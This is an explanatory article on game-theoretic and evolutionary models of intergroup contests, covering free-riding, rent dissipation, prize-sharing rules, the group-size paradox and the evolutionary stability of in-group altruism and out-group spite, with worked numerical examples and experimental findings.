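# Evolution of costly effort and out-group spite in contests between groups

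## How a contest between groups works

In an intergroup contest, members of rival groups spend effort to raise their own group's chance of winning a prize. Wars, elections, strikes, lobbying campaigns and team sports are examples. The effort may be money, time or the risk of injury, and the losers do not get it back. Each member decides alone how much to spend, but the whole group shares the result, so someone who does little can still benefit from a victory won by others' effort.

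Yet people do make great efforts for their groups, and some die for them. In 1871 Charles Darwin observed, in passages quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, that a man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no children to inherit his character, but also that a tribe with many such men would defeat most other tribes. Biologists, economists, psychologists and anthropologists have since asked how natural selection, or the copying of successful habits, could push effort above what a member's own interest would justify, and whether the outcome is loyalty to one's own group, hostility toward the other, or both. They need a model of the contest to work out how much effort a member's own interest would justify.

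### The model

Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, set out a simple version. Groups A and B have n members each. All members choose their efforts at the same time and independently. The efforts within a group add up to a total, X_A or X_B, and group A wins with probability

X_A / (X_A + X_B).

A group's chance of winning is its share of all the effort spent, and if nobody spends any, the chances are even. Economists call any rule that turns efforts into chances a contest success function. This one is the Tullock or lottery form, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, and it works like a raffle in which each unit of effort is a ticket. Other forms favor the group that spends more effort more strongly. At the extreme, the contest is an auction, which that group always wins.

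Each member of the winning group receives Q, the losers receive nothing, and everyone pays for their own effort. A member of group A who spends x therefore expects

Q · X_A / (X_A + X_B) − x.

Here each winner gets Q, whatever the others get, as when a new law benefits every firm in an industry. Dividing a fixed sum among the winners by a sharing rule would change the incentives. *Rent-seeking for pure public goods* (Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg, 1990) gave an early formal analysis of groups competing for prizes that all the winners enjoy.

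### What one member, one group and both groups would choose

If each group has three members (n = 3) and each member of the winning group receives a prize of 60 (Q = 60), the winning group receives 180 in total.

Start with a member who cares only about their own payoff. One more unit of effort raises the group's chance by X_B / (X_A + X_B)². The member values that gain at Q times as much and pays 1 for it, so it makes sense to go on spending until

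Q · X_B / (X_A + X_B)² = 1.

Members of group B face the same condition with the two groups' totals swapped, so the totals must be equal. If X is each group's total, the condition becomes Q/(4X) = 1. Each group's total effort is therefore Q/4, or 15, and each member contributes Q/(4n), or 5, if they split it evenly. This is the self-interested or Nash level, at which nobody can do better by changing only their own effort. Each member's expected payoff is 60/2 − 5 = 25.

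A group's total spending does not depend on its size. A lone fighter with 60 at stake would also spend 15, because whatever a new member adds, the others cut back by the same amount. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2007), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, derived the same result for a laboratory game with a prize of 1,000 points per winner, where a side should spend 250 points whether it has one member or four. They also noted that the theory determines only the side's total. In the example, one member could spend all 15 and the other two nothing, and nobody would gain by spending a different amount.

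Members stop at 5 because spending more would not leave them better off. When each group is spending 15, an extra unit of effort raises the group's chance of winning by about one sixtieth, which is worth 1 to each of its three members. The member who spends the unit gains only as much as they spend, while the two teammates each gain 1 without spending anything more. The group as a whole would gain 3 from the extra unit, but the person deciding whether to spend it gets only a third of that benefit. Free-riding means leaving the group's effort to other members while sharing the benefit.

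Now suppose each group could bind its members to the spending that maximizes their joint payoff. The relevant benefit is then nQ instead of Q, so the same derivation gives a group total of nQ/4, or Q/4 per member. In the example, that is 45 per group and 15 per member. If group A moves to this level while B's members stay at 5, A's chance of winning rises to 75 percent, and its members expect 30 each while B's expect 10. But B has the same opportunity, and once both groups spend 15 per member, the chances are even again and every member's expected payoff has fallen from 25 to 15.

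Self-interest would not keep anyone at an effort of 15. If one member quits while everyone else carries on, the group's chance of winning falls to 40 percent, but the quitter's expected payoff rises from 15 to 24 because the quitter avoids the whole cost of effort. The two teammates' expected payoffs fall to 9 each. To keep effort at the level that is best for the group, a group needs enforcement or members who care about one another.

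One group or the other always collects the 180, so the six people's payoffs add up to 180 minus everything they spend. Their total is highest when nobody spends anything, which gives each group an even chance of winning and each person an expected payoff of 30. This outcome is unstable, because if everyone else spends nothing, a single member who spends 1 is certain to win the prize for their group and ends up with 59.

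| Level of effort, both groups alike | Effort per member | Effort per group | Expected payoff per member | Share of the 180 used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for both groups together | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| Self-interested | 5 | 15 | 25 | 17% |
| Best for each group | 15 | 45 | 15 | 50% |

Effort that helps one's own group can therefore be pure waste for the two groups together. The extra unit described above gives the spender's teammates 2 in total, takes 3 from the three rivals and leaves the spender even, so the six people together lose 1, the unit spent. Abbink and colleagues stressed that this is the reverse of an ordinary public good, such as a shared well, where larger contributions make the group as a whole better off. A real contest may have useful by-products, as a research race does, but the basic model has none. Free-riding, which is usually harmful, can help the two groups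 together by reducing this waste. According to *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, a CESifo working paper, Tullock noticed that societies lose less to fights over political favors than one might expect, and suggested that free-riding inside interest groups was one reason.

*Intergroup Conflict* (Bornstein, 2002) reviews the psychologist Gary Bornstein's research program on this three-way conflict between what is rational for the individual, for the group and for everyone. *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation* (Goren and Bornstein, 2000) uses a game from that program in which each member of two three-person teams decides whether to contribute. Individuals always did better by withholding, a team always did better if all its members contributed, and all six people did better if nobody contributed than if everybody did. Low effort in such a game may mean that each team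 failed to mobilize its members or that the two teams made peace. In the lottery contest, a group of self-interested members still spends something, but low effort is no easier to interpret.

### Measuring the waste and the excess

Dissipation is the share of the prize's total value that the contestants together use up in competing for it. At the self-interested level, the two groups together spend 30 for a prize worth 180, so dissipation is one sixth. Full dissipation would require each of the six people to spend 30. At the level that is best for each group, dissipation is one half, the same as between two lone fighters, because a group that acts as one is in effect a single fighter with a larger prize. The general formula for self-interested groups is 1/(2n), so dissipation shrinks as groups grow. *Public Goods, Rent Dissipation, and Candidate Competition*, a 1990 article, shows that total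 spending on prizes of this kind stays below the average stake of an individual contender. In the example, total spending is 30 and the average stake is 60.

Overspending means spending above the self-interested level, which here is 5 per member. A person who spends 15 overspends by 10 and spends three times that level, even though 15 is what the group would want. *Overbidding in contests* (Sylwestrzak, 2025) uses "overbidding" in the same sense, for spending beyond what the equilibrium model predicts. The term does not imply that the spending is foolish. Nor is spending 5 each harmless, since the six people would jointly choose to spend less.

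The benchmark assumes that group members are purely self-interested, fully rational and correct about what others will do (Sheremeta, 2015, *Behavior in Group Contests*). Overspending shows that at least one of these assumptions has failed, but not which one. A member who overspends may care about teammates, dislike the rivals, enjoy winning for its own sake or miscalculate.

### Altruism, spite and parochialism

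Two of those possibilities fit neatly into the model. Konrad and Morath let each member maximize their own payoff, plus a times the sum of their teammates' payoffs, minus s times the sum of the rivals' payoffs. In-group altruism is a positive a: the member gives weight to what teammates get, at a cost to themselves. Out-group spite is a positive s: the member gives negative weight to what the rivals get, and so will pay to lower it. If everyone has the same two weights, each spends

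Q · (1 + a(n − 1) + sn) / (4n).

The bracket adds up a member's reasons for spending. A slightly better chance of winning has a weight of 1 for oneself, a for each of the n − 1 teammates who gain, and s for each of the n rivals who lose. When a and s are both zero, effort is 5. When a = 1 and s = 0, people value a teammate's payoff as highly as their own, and effort is 15, the group's best level. But effort is also 15 when a = 0 and s = 2/3, so an observer could not tell an altruistic group from a spiteful one by its spending alone. When a and s are both 1, effort reaches 30 per member and uses up the whole prize.

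Even a purely selfish member hurts the rivals as a side effect of wanting to win. At the benchmark, each unit of effort takes about 1 from each rival, so a harmful act is poor evidence of a spiteful motive. To detect spite, a researcher has to find or create a situation where people can hurt the other group without helping their own, and see whether they give up some of their own payoff to do it.

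Biologists use these words differently, which has caused confusion. In biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an organism behaves altruistically when it benefits others while reducing its own expected number of offspring. Intentions do not matter, so a sterile worker ant qualifies. Biological altruism therefore depends on an act's effects, whereas the economist's weights a and s describe what a person wants. A soldier who fights purely from hatred of the enemy might have a = 0 and still be a biological altruist, if fighting left him with fewer children and his comrades with more.

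Parochialism is favoring one's own group over others. It can be as mild as choosing trading partners from one's own village. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) uses the word in a stronger sense, for hostility toward other groups, and in its model parochial people forgo the gains of peaceful exchange with outsiders. Parochial altruism combines this hostility with altruism toward one's own group. A person can have one trait without the other, since a generous villager may be friendly to strangers and a hostile one may do nothing for the neighbors. *How group loyalty and helpfulness determine our conflict behavior* (Max Planck Society, 2025) describes the work of a team that developed a way to measure the two traits independently in people and found them related.

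### What selection needs

So far the weights a and s have been taken as given. An evolutionary explanation has to account for where they come from, and this requires certain conditions. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave the usual list of three: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in these respects. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thought this was perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory of natural selection, but that it would benefit from being reformulated.

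Selection can act through a contest only if three conditions hold. Members must vary in how much effort they put in, or in the loyalties and hatreds that motivate it. They must pass these traits on, through genes or because other people copy them. And the payoff from the contest must affect how many descendants or imitators a person has. If the prize has little effect on a person's life overall, or if people copy their elders regardless of who prospered, selection through the contest will be weak or absent.

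Where the conditions hold, whether selection favors effort depends on whom the high-effort member is compared with. Teammates share the same fate, so within a group, a member who puts in less effort always does better than one who puts in more, by exactly the effort saved. In the example, the member who quit had an expected payoff of 24, while the two who carried on had 9 each. This is why Choi and Bowles consider neither altruism nor parochialism likely to survive a process that simply rewards higher payoffs. Between groups, the ranking is reversed. When A's members put in 15 each and B's put in 5, A's members had an expected payoff of 30 each and B's had 10.

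## What the prize is, how it is shared, and when larger groups win

How strongly these two rankings conflict depends on the prize. In the example, each winner received 60 regardless of the number of teammates. Economists call such a prize public, meaning within the winning group, since the losers may get nothing. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) give the examples of a shorter working day, abortion rights and a 10 percent tariff, which protects each domestic producer equally well whether there are five of them or fifty. A private prize is a fixed sum that the winners have to divide. Their examples include an extra billion dollars for Medicare and an allocation of water rights. A herd of captured cattle would also be a private prize.

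With three people on each side, a fixed sum of 180, shared equally, also gives each winner 60, so self-interested members again spend 5 each. If one group grows from three to six, a public prize still gives each winner 60, making victory worth 360 to that group, while a fixed sum of 180 gives each winner only 30. The larger group's total effort stays the same with a public prize of the kind Katz and colleagues analyzed. With a fixed sum, the total falls because the original members cut back by more than the new ones add.

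### Equal shares or reward by effort

A group can also change its members' incentives by changing how it divides the winnings. The economist Shmuel Nitzan (1991), in *Collective Rent Dissipation*, studied groups that share part of the prize equally and the rest in proportion to effort. If k is the part that goes by effort and V is the whole prize, a member of the winning group A who spent x receives

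V · [(1 − k)/n + k · x/X_A].

At k = 0 everyone gets the same share, and at k = 1 someone who contributed a third of the group's effort takes a third of the prize. In that second case, a member's expected payoff is the group's chance of winning, times the member's share of 180, minus x:

180 · X_A/(X_A + X_B) · x/X_A − x = 180 · x/(X_A + X_B) − x.

The group's own total cancels out, so each of the six people is now in effect competing alone for the entire 180, and the division into groups makes no difference. Each person spends 25, for a total of 150, and has an expected payoff of 5.

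Free-riding has disappeared, since a member who spends nothing now receives nothing. But each member spends 25, far more than the 15 that would be best for the group. At 25 each, one more unit of effort brings the spender an expected gain of 1, just enough to offset the unit spent. Of that gain, 0.2 comes from the group's better chance of winning and 0.8 comes out of the teammates' shares. The group as a whole gains 0.6, which is less than the unit spent.

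| Part of the 180 that goes by effort | Effort per member | Expected payoff per member | Share of the 180 used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 | 17% |
| Half | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| All | 25 | 5 | 83% |

For two groups of n members each, the fraction of the prize dissipated is (1 + 2k(n − 1))/(2n). As the groups grow, waste therefore falls under equal sharing and rises under reward by effort. With ten members a side, equal sharing wastes 5 percent of the prize and reward by effort wastes 95 percent. *The effect of number and size of interest groups on social rent dissipation* (Sun and Ng, 1999) likewise finds that when groups are alike, total waste is lower the more equally they share. Laboratory evidence supports the prediction about individuals. People spend more when their reward is proportional to their performance, according to Sheremeta's review.

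The middle row of the table shows that under the half-and-half rule, purely selfish members spend 15 each, which is the best level for the group. A member who spent nothing would lower their own expected payoff from 15 to 12. Under equal sharing, the same 15 would be overspending. Anyone measuring overspending therefore needs to know how the group divides its winnings. Otherwise they could easily mistake the effect of a well-designed reward for loyalty or hatred of the rivals.

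When one group shares the prize equally and the other shares it strictly by effort, there is no equilibrium in which both groups spend something. Nitzan's companion article, *Rent-Seeking with Non-identical Sharing Rules*, concluded that no equilibrium exists, but in the example there is one in which the equal-sharing group spends nothing. The three members of the other group compete among themselves for the 180 and spend 40 each, for a total of 120. Against that total, a member of the equal-sharing group, whose share of the prize would be 60, would gain only half a unit for each unit of effort.

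Rewarding members in proportion to effort also has practical limits. Someone has to observe how much each member contributed, and the prize has to be divisible, which rules out benefits such as a safer border.

### Olson's argument

The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), made the best-known argument that larger groups are at a disadvantage. Esteban and Ray quote his conclusion that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." They explain that in a larger group one person's shirking makes less noticeable difference to the result, and that each member's share is smaller if the prize is even partly private. They also quote an earlier version by Vilfredo Pareto, in which a measure costs a thousand people one franc each and gives a single person a thousand francs. That person will work hard for the measure, and the thousand will barely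 resist.

Suppose a group of three competes with a group of six for a fixed prize of 180, which the winning group shares equally among its members. Each member gets 60 if the small group wins and 30 if the large group wins. The small group spends about 13 in total and the large group about 7, so the small group wins two times out of three, a result known as the group-size paradox.

The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) thought that Olson's claim seemed plausible at first but failed under close technical analysis and conflicted with empirical research. By the time Esteban and Ray wrote, the usual compromise was that Olson was right about private prizes and wrong about public ones. They argued that this view overlooked the cost of effort.

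### When costs rise steeply

The calculations so far assume that every unit of effort costs a member the same. Esteban and Ray kept the lottery form of the contest and equal sharing but let each further unit cost more than the last. The outcome in their model depends on the elasticity of marginal cost, e, which is the percentage by which the cost of one more unit rises when a member's effort rises by 1 percent. It is 0 if all units cost the same, and 1 if cost is quadratic, meaning that doubling one's effort quadruples its total cost.

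They also allowed for prizes that are partly public and partly private. Let θ be the public part of what a winner receives, as a fraction of everything that winner receives. The larger of two groups is at least as likely to win if

θ ≥ 1 − e,

with θ taken for the smaller group. If a winner in a group of three enjoys a public benefit worth 20 and also gets 60 as a share of a fixed sum, θ is one quarter, and an elasticity of three quarters is enough. As groups grow, each member's slice of the fixed sum shrinks while the public benefit does not, so θ rises and the condition becomes easier to meet. When e is above 1, the larger group has the advantage even if the prize is wholly private.

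Their equilibrium condition gives the following chances for the group of six against the group of three.

| Cost of a member's effort | e | Fixed sum to divide | Public prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every unit | 0 | 33% | 50% |
| Quadratic | 1 | 50% | 59% |
| Cubic | 2 | 56% | 61% |

When the cost of effort rises steeply, the total cost of a given amount of work is lower if many people each do a little than if a few people each do a lot. Each member of the group of six has half as much at stake in the fixed sum as each member of the group of three. Other things equal, with quadratic costs each of the six would give half as much effort, so the two groups' total effort would be the same. With cubic costs each would give only about 30 percent less, so the group of six would give more effort in total.

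Esteban and Ray think the assumption is usually realistic. Each hour a person gives is harder to spare than the last, because the day has only 24 hours. The same is true of money if people cannot borrow freely and must cut their own spending. They infer that campaigns by poorer people, who give mostly time, will tend to involve large groups, while wealthy lobbies that can write checks will stay small. Riaz, Shogren and Johnson (1995), in *A General-Model of Rent-Seeking for Public-Goods*, reached a compatible result for public prizes by letting people weigh the prize against their private consumption. Members still free-rode, but existing members no longer cut back by as much as new members added, so a group's spending rose with its size.

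Esteban and Ray offer informal evidence against Olson's claim that small groups are more effective. Rulers have long tried to divide their opponents, which would be foolish if Olson were right, and interest groups tend to present themselves as broad, though his argument implies that they should splinter. Both observations fit Esteban and Ray's theory, but neither tests it, because a divided opposition might be weak for other reasons, such as poor coordination.

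A larger group can win more often while its members do worse than those of a smaller group. Esteban and Ray proved that when the prize is wholly private, members of larger groups always have lower expected payoffs than members of smaller ones, whatever the cost of effort. In the cubic case above, the group of six wins 56 percent of the time, but each of its members expects a payoff of about 16, compared with about 25 for each member of the group of three. When the prize is wholly public, members of the larger group have the higher expected payoffs. This matters for evolution because selection acts on payoffs rather than on how often a group wins.

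The paradox also depends on equal sharing. If both groups divide the prize in proportion to effort, the members of the groups of three and six act as nine individual contestants who all spend the same amount, and the larger group wins two thirds of the time even with constant costs. *Prize sharing in collective contests* finds that the larger group always has the better chance when groups choose their own sharing rules and members can't see other groups' rules. A large group can discourage free-riding by giving more of the prize to members who work harder, as long as it can observe their effort.

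### When members care about one another

Altruism can have some of the same effect. Hu and Treich (2018), in *Intergroup conflict with intragroup altruism*, took in-group altruism as given and studied its effect on a contest with constant costs. Each member puts a weight a on every teammate's payoff, as in the formula from Konrad and Morath. In a group of n, a prize worth w to each winner therefore motivates a member as much as a prize of w · (1 + a(n − 1)) would motivate a selfish one. The multiplier grows with group size because each member has more teammates to care about.

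Whether that outweighs the smaller shares depends on how public the prize is. If λ is the public fraction of the prize and the groups have n and m members with the same a, the larger group has the better chance when

a > (1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λnm).

If each winner receives 90 outright plus an equal share of another 90, so that λ is one half, six selfish people facing three selfish people win 47 percent of the time. With a weight a of just over 0.05 on each teammate's payoff, the six win more often than the three. If the whole prize is a fixed sum to divide, altruism can narrow the larger group's disadvantage but not reverse it. The six then win 33 percent of the time when everyone is selfish, 47 percent at a = 0.5, and 50 percent only at a = 1, when everyone values a teammate's payoff as much as their own.

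Hu and Treich also showed that more altruism in either group always raises the two groups' total effort, even when it leads the other group to put in less. When the groups are the same size, members of the more altruistic group earn more in material terms than their rivals. The model does not explain how altruism could last within a group where less altruistic members save effort.

### Tests of size and division

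Experimental evidence goes against the paradox. Sheremeta reports that in every laboratory study of group size up to 2015, larger groups were more likely to win, even where theory predicted the opposite. Rising costs are unlikely to explain this, because effort in the usual laboratory contest is money and every unit costs the same. Something must lead members of larger groups to depart from self-interested effort, possibly altruism toward teammates or enjoyment of winning.

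Equal sharing does not reliably produce free-riding outside the laboratory either, at least when groups compete. Sheremeta describes a 1993 field experiment in which Ido Erev and colleagues paid people to pick oranges. Some earned money for their own picking, some split their group's earnings equally, and some could also win a bonus if their group picked more than another group. People in the contest picked 35 percent more, and their output tended to rise over time, while output under the other two schemes tended to fall.

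Kiss, Rosa-Garcia and Zhukova (2019), in *Coopetition in group contest*, tested a rule that gave members of the winning group a smaller share of the prize the more they had contributed. They modelled it on a breakaway in a cycling race, where the riders who take the most turns at the front help the group stay ahead but tire themselves out for the final sprint. Under this rule, a self-interested person should contribute nothing, and zero contributions are also best for everyone together. The experiment compared the rule with equal sharing in two sessions, each with 14 groups of four. People contributed much less when contributing reduced their share, but they still contributed something. Those who had given more in a separate public goods game, where there was no rival group, also gave more in the contest under both rules, which suggests that a general habit of cooperating is part of why people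 contribute more than self-interest predicts. Competitiveness helped explain contributions only under the rule that punished effort.

Allies can do worse against an enemy when they expect to quarrel over the prize afterward. In an experiment by Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015), allies who had defeated a common enemy could share the prize peacefully or fight each other for it. They fought more often when peaceful sharing would have given one ally more than the other. Expecting this, allies with unequal shares did worse against the enemy. Nonbinding promises not to attack each other made no difference.

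Unequal shares can also give some members a private interest in starting a conflict. Suppose that in each group of three, one privileged member would take 120 of the 180 and the other two would take 30 each, regardless of effort. With constant costs, self-interested play would have only the privileged members spend anything, at 30 each. Compared with equal sharing, total waste doubles from 30 to 60. A privileged member's expected payoff rises from 25 to 30, but each of the others drops from 25 to 15, so the group's total expected payoff falls from 75 to 60.

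Doğan, Glowacki and Rusch (2018), in *Spoils Division Rules Shape Aggression Between Natural Groups*, ran a contest experiment with members of three Ethiopian societies and varied how the winners shared the benefits. Relations between some of these societies are peaceful, and between others violent. Under equal sharing, people contributed more when relations between the two groups were hostile. Under unequal sharing, privileged participants used offensive strategies and disadvantaged participants used defensive ones, whether the groups were friends or enemies.

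The researchers set the sharing rule, so the shift in strategies is good evidence that how the prize is shared matters. The effect of hostility is harder to interpret, because the researchers did not assign these societies their enemies, and pairs with violent relations may differ from peaceful pairs in other ways. Higher contributions against an enemy could also come from spite, fear of what the enemy will do, or stronger loyalty to one's own group. Still, the pattern suggests that a large enough personal stake can matter more to people than the history between the groups.

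Whether inequality helps a group win depends on what fighting requires. In the lottery contest, a group whose privileged member stands to gain 120 would beat an equal-sharing group two times out of three, because one highly motivated person can supply all the effort. Pandit, Pradhan and van Schaik (2017), in *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies*, reached the opposite conclusion for wars that need many willing fighters. In their model, each man joins only if victory would leave him better off, and the attackers must be able to overpower the defending coalition. Egalitarian groups then tend to defeat more despotic groups, even when the despotic groups are stronger, because a despot's followers have little reason to join.

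## Why evolution can favor spending more than self-interest would

The models described so far either assume that members are selfish or take their altruism as given. Konrad and Morath found that selection can push effort above the self-interested level when few people are competing, because people in a small population can get ahead by making others worse off. This seems surprising because a member who spends less than their teammates gets the same result and keeps what they saved.

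### Beating the average

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a rare mutant with a different strategy, whether from a changed gene or a new idea, does no better than the rest. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who developed the concept in the 1970s, had very large populations in mind. One mutant cannot noticeably change the average payoff of millions of others, so it can beat that average only by raising its own payoff.

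Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition to populations of any size. In a population of six, a mutant can get ahead of the other five by lowering their average payoff as well as by raising its own. Schaffer found that stable behavior is then "spiteful," meaning that it both raises a player's own payoff and reduces competitors' payoffs, and that this tendency grows as the population shrinks. The players need not intend any harm. Selection favors higher relative payoffs, so it favors an act that lowers the performer's payoff by 1 and everyone else's by 2.

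Konrad and Morath applied this definition to two groups of n members in the lottery contest. In the running example, each group has three members, and each member of the winning group receives 60. Self-interested members spend 5 each and have an expected payoff of 25. If one member of group A spends 6 instead, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51.6 percent.

| | Effort | Expected payoff |
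|---|---|---|
| The mutant | 6 | 24.97 |
| Each of the two teammates | 5 | 25.97 |
| Each of the three rivals | 5 | 24.03 |
| Average of the five others | 5 | 24.81 |

The mutant has lost 0.03, but the others have lost 0.19 on average, so the mutant is now ahead of their average and spending 6 can spread.

A member's effort therefore affects its relative standing in two opposing ways. It raises that standing by hurting rivals and lowers it by helping teammates who did not make the effort. The first effect is larger because a member always has one more rival than teammates. When A's chance rises by an amount worth 1 to the mutant, the two teammates gain 1 each and the three rivals lose 1 each. The five others lose 0.2 on average, so the mutant gains 1.2 relative to them.

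### How much overspending is stable

The same reasoning works for any group size. Let everyone spend x except one mutant, who spends y, and let p be the chance that the mutant's group wins. The mutant's expected payoff minus the average of the other 2n − 1 people is

2n/(2n − 1) · Q · (p − 1/2) − (y − x).

Someone who maximizes this behaves like a self-interested member competing for a prize worth 2n/(2n − 1) times as much. In the example, the prize of 60 in effect becomes 72. Since self-interested effort is Q/(4n), multiplying it by the same factor gives the stable effort:

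Q / (2(2n − 1)).

For n = 3 and Q = 60, that is 6. When all six people spend 6, each expects 24, and no mutant can do better than the average of the others. A mutant who spends 5 gains slightly, to 24.14, but the others' average rises to 24.17 because the three rivals benefit. A mutant who spends 7 gets 23.81, while the others average 23.84.

The factor 2n/(2n − 1) means that members overspend by a fraction 1/(2n − 1) of the self-interested level.

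| Members per group | Self-interested effort | Stable effort | Overspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10 | 33% |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.58 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.303 | 1% |

The percentages in the last column are also the shares of the prize that stable effort uses up. Two lone fighters spend 30 each on a prize of 60, using up all of it, compared with half at the self-interested level. Two groups of three use up a fifth instead of a sixth. Each winner in the table gets 60, but the percentages would be the same if the winners split a fixed sum equally.

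This mechanism therefore produces little overspending except in the smallest groups. In the example, it raises effort from 5 to 6, while each group would do best if its members spent 15. For two bands of 50 fighters, it raises an already tiny self-interested effort by 1 percent, so it cannot explain why anyone would risk death in battle.

### The same result for individuals

Economists had already found this pattern in contests without groups. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, showed that evolutionarily stable effort differs from self-interested effort and can exceed the value of the prize. With N people each competing for themselves, the stable level is N/(N − 1) times the self-interested one. Konrad and Morath's factor is the same, where N is the 2n people in the two groups combined. Because group members free-ride, self-interested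 effort is lower than in a contest between individuals, but the ratio of stable to self-interested effort is unchanged.

In *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018) found that the factor stays the same when contestants do not know how many others will take part. If people must also pay to enter, at least as many enter under evolutionary pressure as under self-interest, and their total spending on entry and effort can exceed the prize.

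Stable spending can also exceed the value of the prize when the contest favors the bigger spender more strongly than a lottery does. In an auction where both sides pay what they bid, two self-interested bidders would each bid half the prize's value on average. At the evolutionarily stable level, however, each bids the full value, so together they spend twice what the prize is worth.

Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, argued that such comparisons use the wrong value for the prize. Resources in nature are limited, so the losers go without whatever the winner takes. If two animals compete for food worth 60, the winner ends up 60 ahead of the other and the loser 60 behind, so the difference between winning and losing is 120. Leininger proved that evolutionarily stable behavior in a contest is identical to self-interested behavior in a contest where the losers have to provide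 the winner's prize. Relative to this larger stake, contestants never spend too much. The argument changes the value that spending is compared with, but not the predicted effort, which is still more than people would spend if they cared only about their own payoff and losers gave up nothing beyond their effort.

### Altruism or spite

In the analysis so far, people inherit or copy a fixed level of effort. Konrad and Morath then let selection act on preferences instead. In this indirect evolutionary approach, which the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, people choose the effort that best satisfies their preferences, and the resulting material payoffs determine which preferences spread.

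With three members a side and a prize of 60, people who share the same weights a (altruism) and s (spite) each spend 5 · (1 + 2a + 3s). A pair of weights is stable if it leads people to spend 6, which requires 2a + 3s = 0.2. For groups of any size n greater than one, the condition is

a = 1/((2n − 1)(n − 1)) − ns/(n − 1), with a and s both zero or more.

| Altruism toward each teammate (a) | Spite toward each rival (s) | Effort |
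|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 1/30 | 6 |
| 0 | 1/15 | 6 |

A population of mild altruists with no spite toward rivals is stable, and so is one of mildly spiteful people who don't care about their teammates. Konrad and Morath describe altruism and spite as substitutes, since a population with more of one needs less of the other to reach the same effort. Someone with a = 0.1 and s = 1/15 would spend 7 and fall behind. Every pair of weights on the line leads to the same behavior, so the model predicts how much people will spend but not whether altruism or spite motivates them. Nothing in the model would stop a population from drifting from altruism to spite.

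The theorem also offers less support for altruism than it may appear to. Selection here rewards beating the average of the other five. A person who wanted exactly that would give each of them, teammates included, a weight of −0.2, and would also spend 6. Konrad and Morath excluded such people by considering only weights of zero or more. Within that range, they showed that kindness to teammates can survive selection, because its only effect in this contest is to bring effort to the right level. If members could also help one another in ways that did not improve the group's chances, a kind member would lose by helping and gain no advantage over the rivals.

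The stable weights are small and shrink quickly as groups grow. With ten members on each side, a can be at most about 0.006 and s at most about 0.005. Konrad and Morath suggest that researchers could test the prediction that both feelings weaken in larger groups.

### What members believe about one another

People in this model cannot see one another's preferences, so they choose their effort based on what they believe others will do. Konrad and Morath assume "robust beliefs", meaning that each person is certain everyone else shares their preferences. An altruist therefore spends the amount that would be best if everyone else were an altruist, whatever the others' actual preferences. These beliefs are correct until a mutant with different preferences arrives and makes some of them wrong. Because the contest takes place only once, nobody has time to correct them.

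The assumption that preferences are hidden rules out another way for altruism or spite to be advantageous. If rivals could see that someone was unusually spiteful, they might change their own effort in response, and the spiteful person could benefit from that change. When rivals can't see a mutant's preferences, those preferences have no effect on what the rivals do.

Konrad and Morath showed that the same preferences are stable even if a mutant knows what everyone else is like. A selfish mutant among people who spend 6 spends 5 if he wrongly believes that everyone else is selfish too. If he knew that the others were spending 6, he would cut back further, to about 2.9, and would expect a payoff of 24.27. The other five would then average 24.57, so the better-informed mutant would fall further behind than the mistaken one.

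### No need for relatives or lasting groups

Konrad and Morath point out that the result does not change if everyone is reassigned to new groups after each contest. Which preferences spread depends on how each person does compared with all the others in the population, whichever side they were on. Groups therefore do not have to last long enough to outcompete or replace each other, as group selection requires, and teammates do not have to be relatives.

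Some biologists would describe the same process in terms of kinship. W. D. Hamilton measured relatedness against the average for the whole population, including the actor. Since people are perfectly related to themselves, everyone else falls slightly below that average, and in a well-mixed population of N their relatedness to the actor is −1/(N − 1). With six people this is −0.2, the same weight that selection places on the other five in the contest. Several later researchers concluded that selection in small populations could favor harming others indiscriminately, even when this also harmed the actor.

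Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argued that this harm is selfish. In biology, an act is spiteful only if it reduces the number of surviving offspring of both the actor and someone else. In a small population with a fixed number of places in the next generation, harming others frees places for one's own offspring. If six places were divided among people in proportion to their payoffs, a mutant who spent 6 while everyone else spent 5 would get a smaller payoff than by spending 5, but would expect 1.005 places instead of 1.

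Patel and colleagues' main example is a theory that animals defend territories larger than they need in order to keep others out. They reworked the original model and got the same territory size, but found that the owners benefited through their offspring, who faced less competition for space. They concluded that true spite requires an animal to direct harm at individuals less genetically similar to it than the others who benefit. Members of randomly reshuffled groups cannot do this, so Konrad and Morath's group members are selfish by the biologist's definition, even when they want their rivals to suffer.

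### How far the result extends

Overspending in this model depends on only a few people competing for descendants or imitators, and the model treats the two groups as the entire population. If the six people belonged to a well-mixed population of 600 that competed in a hundred separate contests, harming three rivals would barely change the average of the other 599. The factor would fall from 6/5 to 600/599, and stable effort from 6 to about 5.01. The review *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) reports more generally that when preferences are hidden and people meet at random, self-interest is stable in large populations but often not in small ones. Large populations can still favor harm if competition is local, as it is among wasp larvae inside a single host. For people, the model would need similarly local competition, such as between two neighboring villages whose members compete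 mainly with each other for land or spouses.

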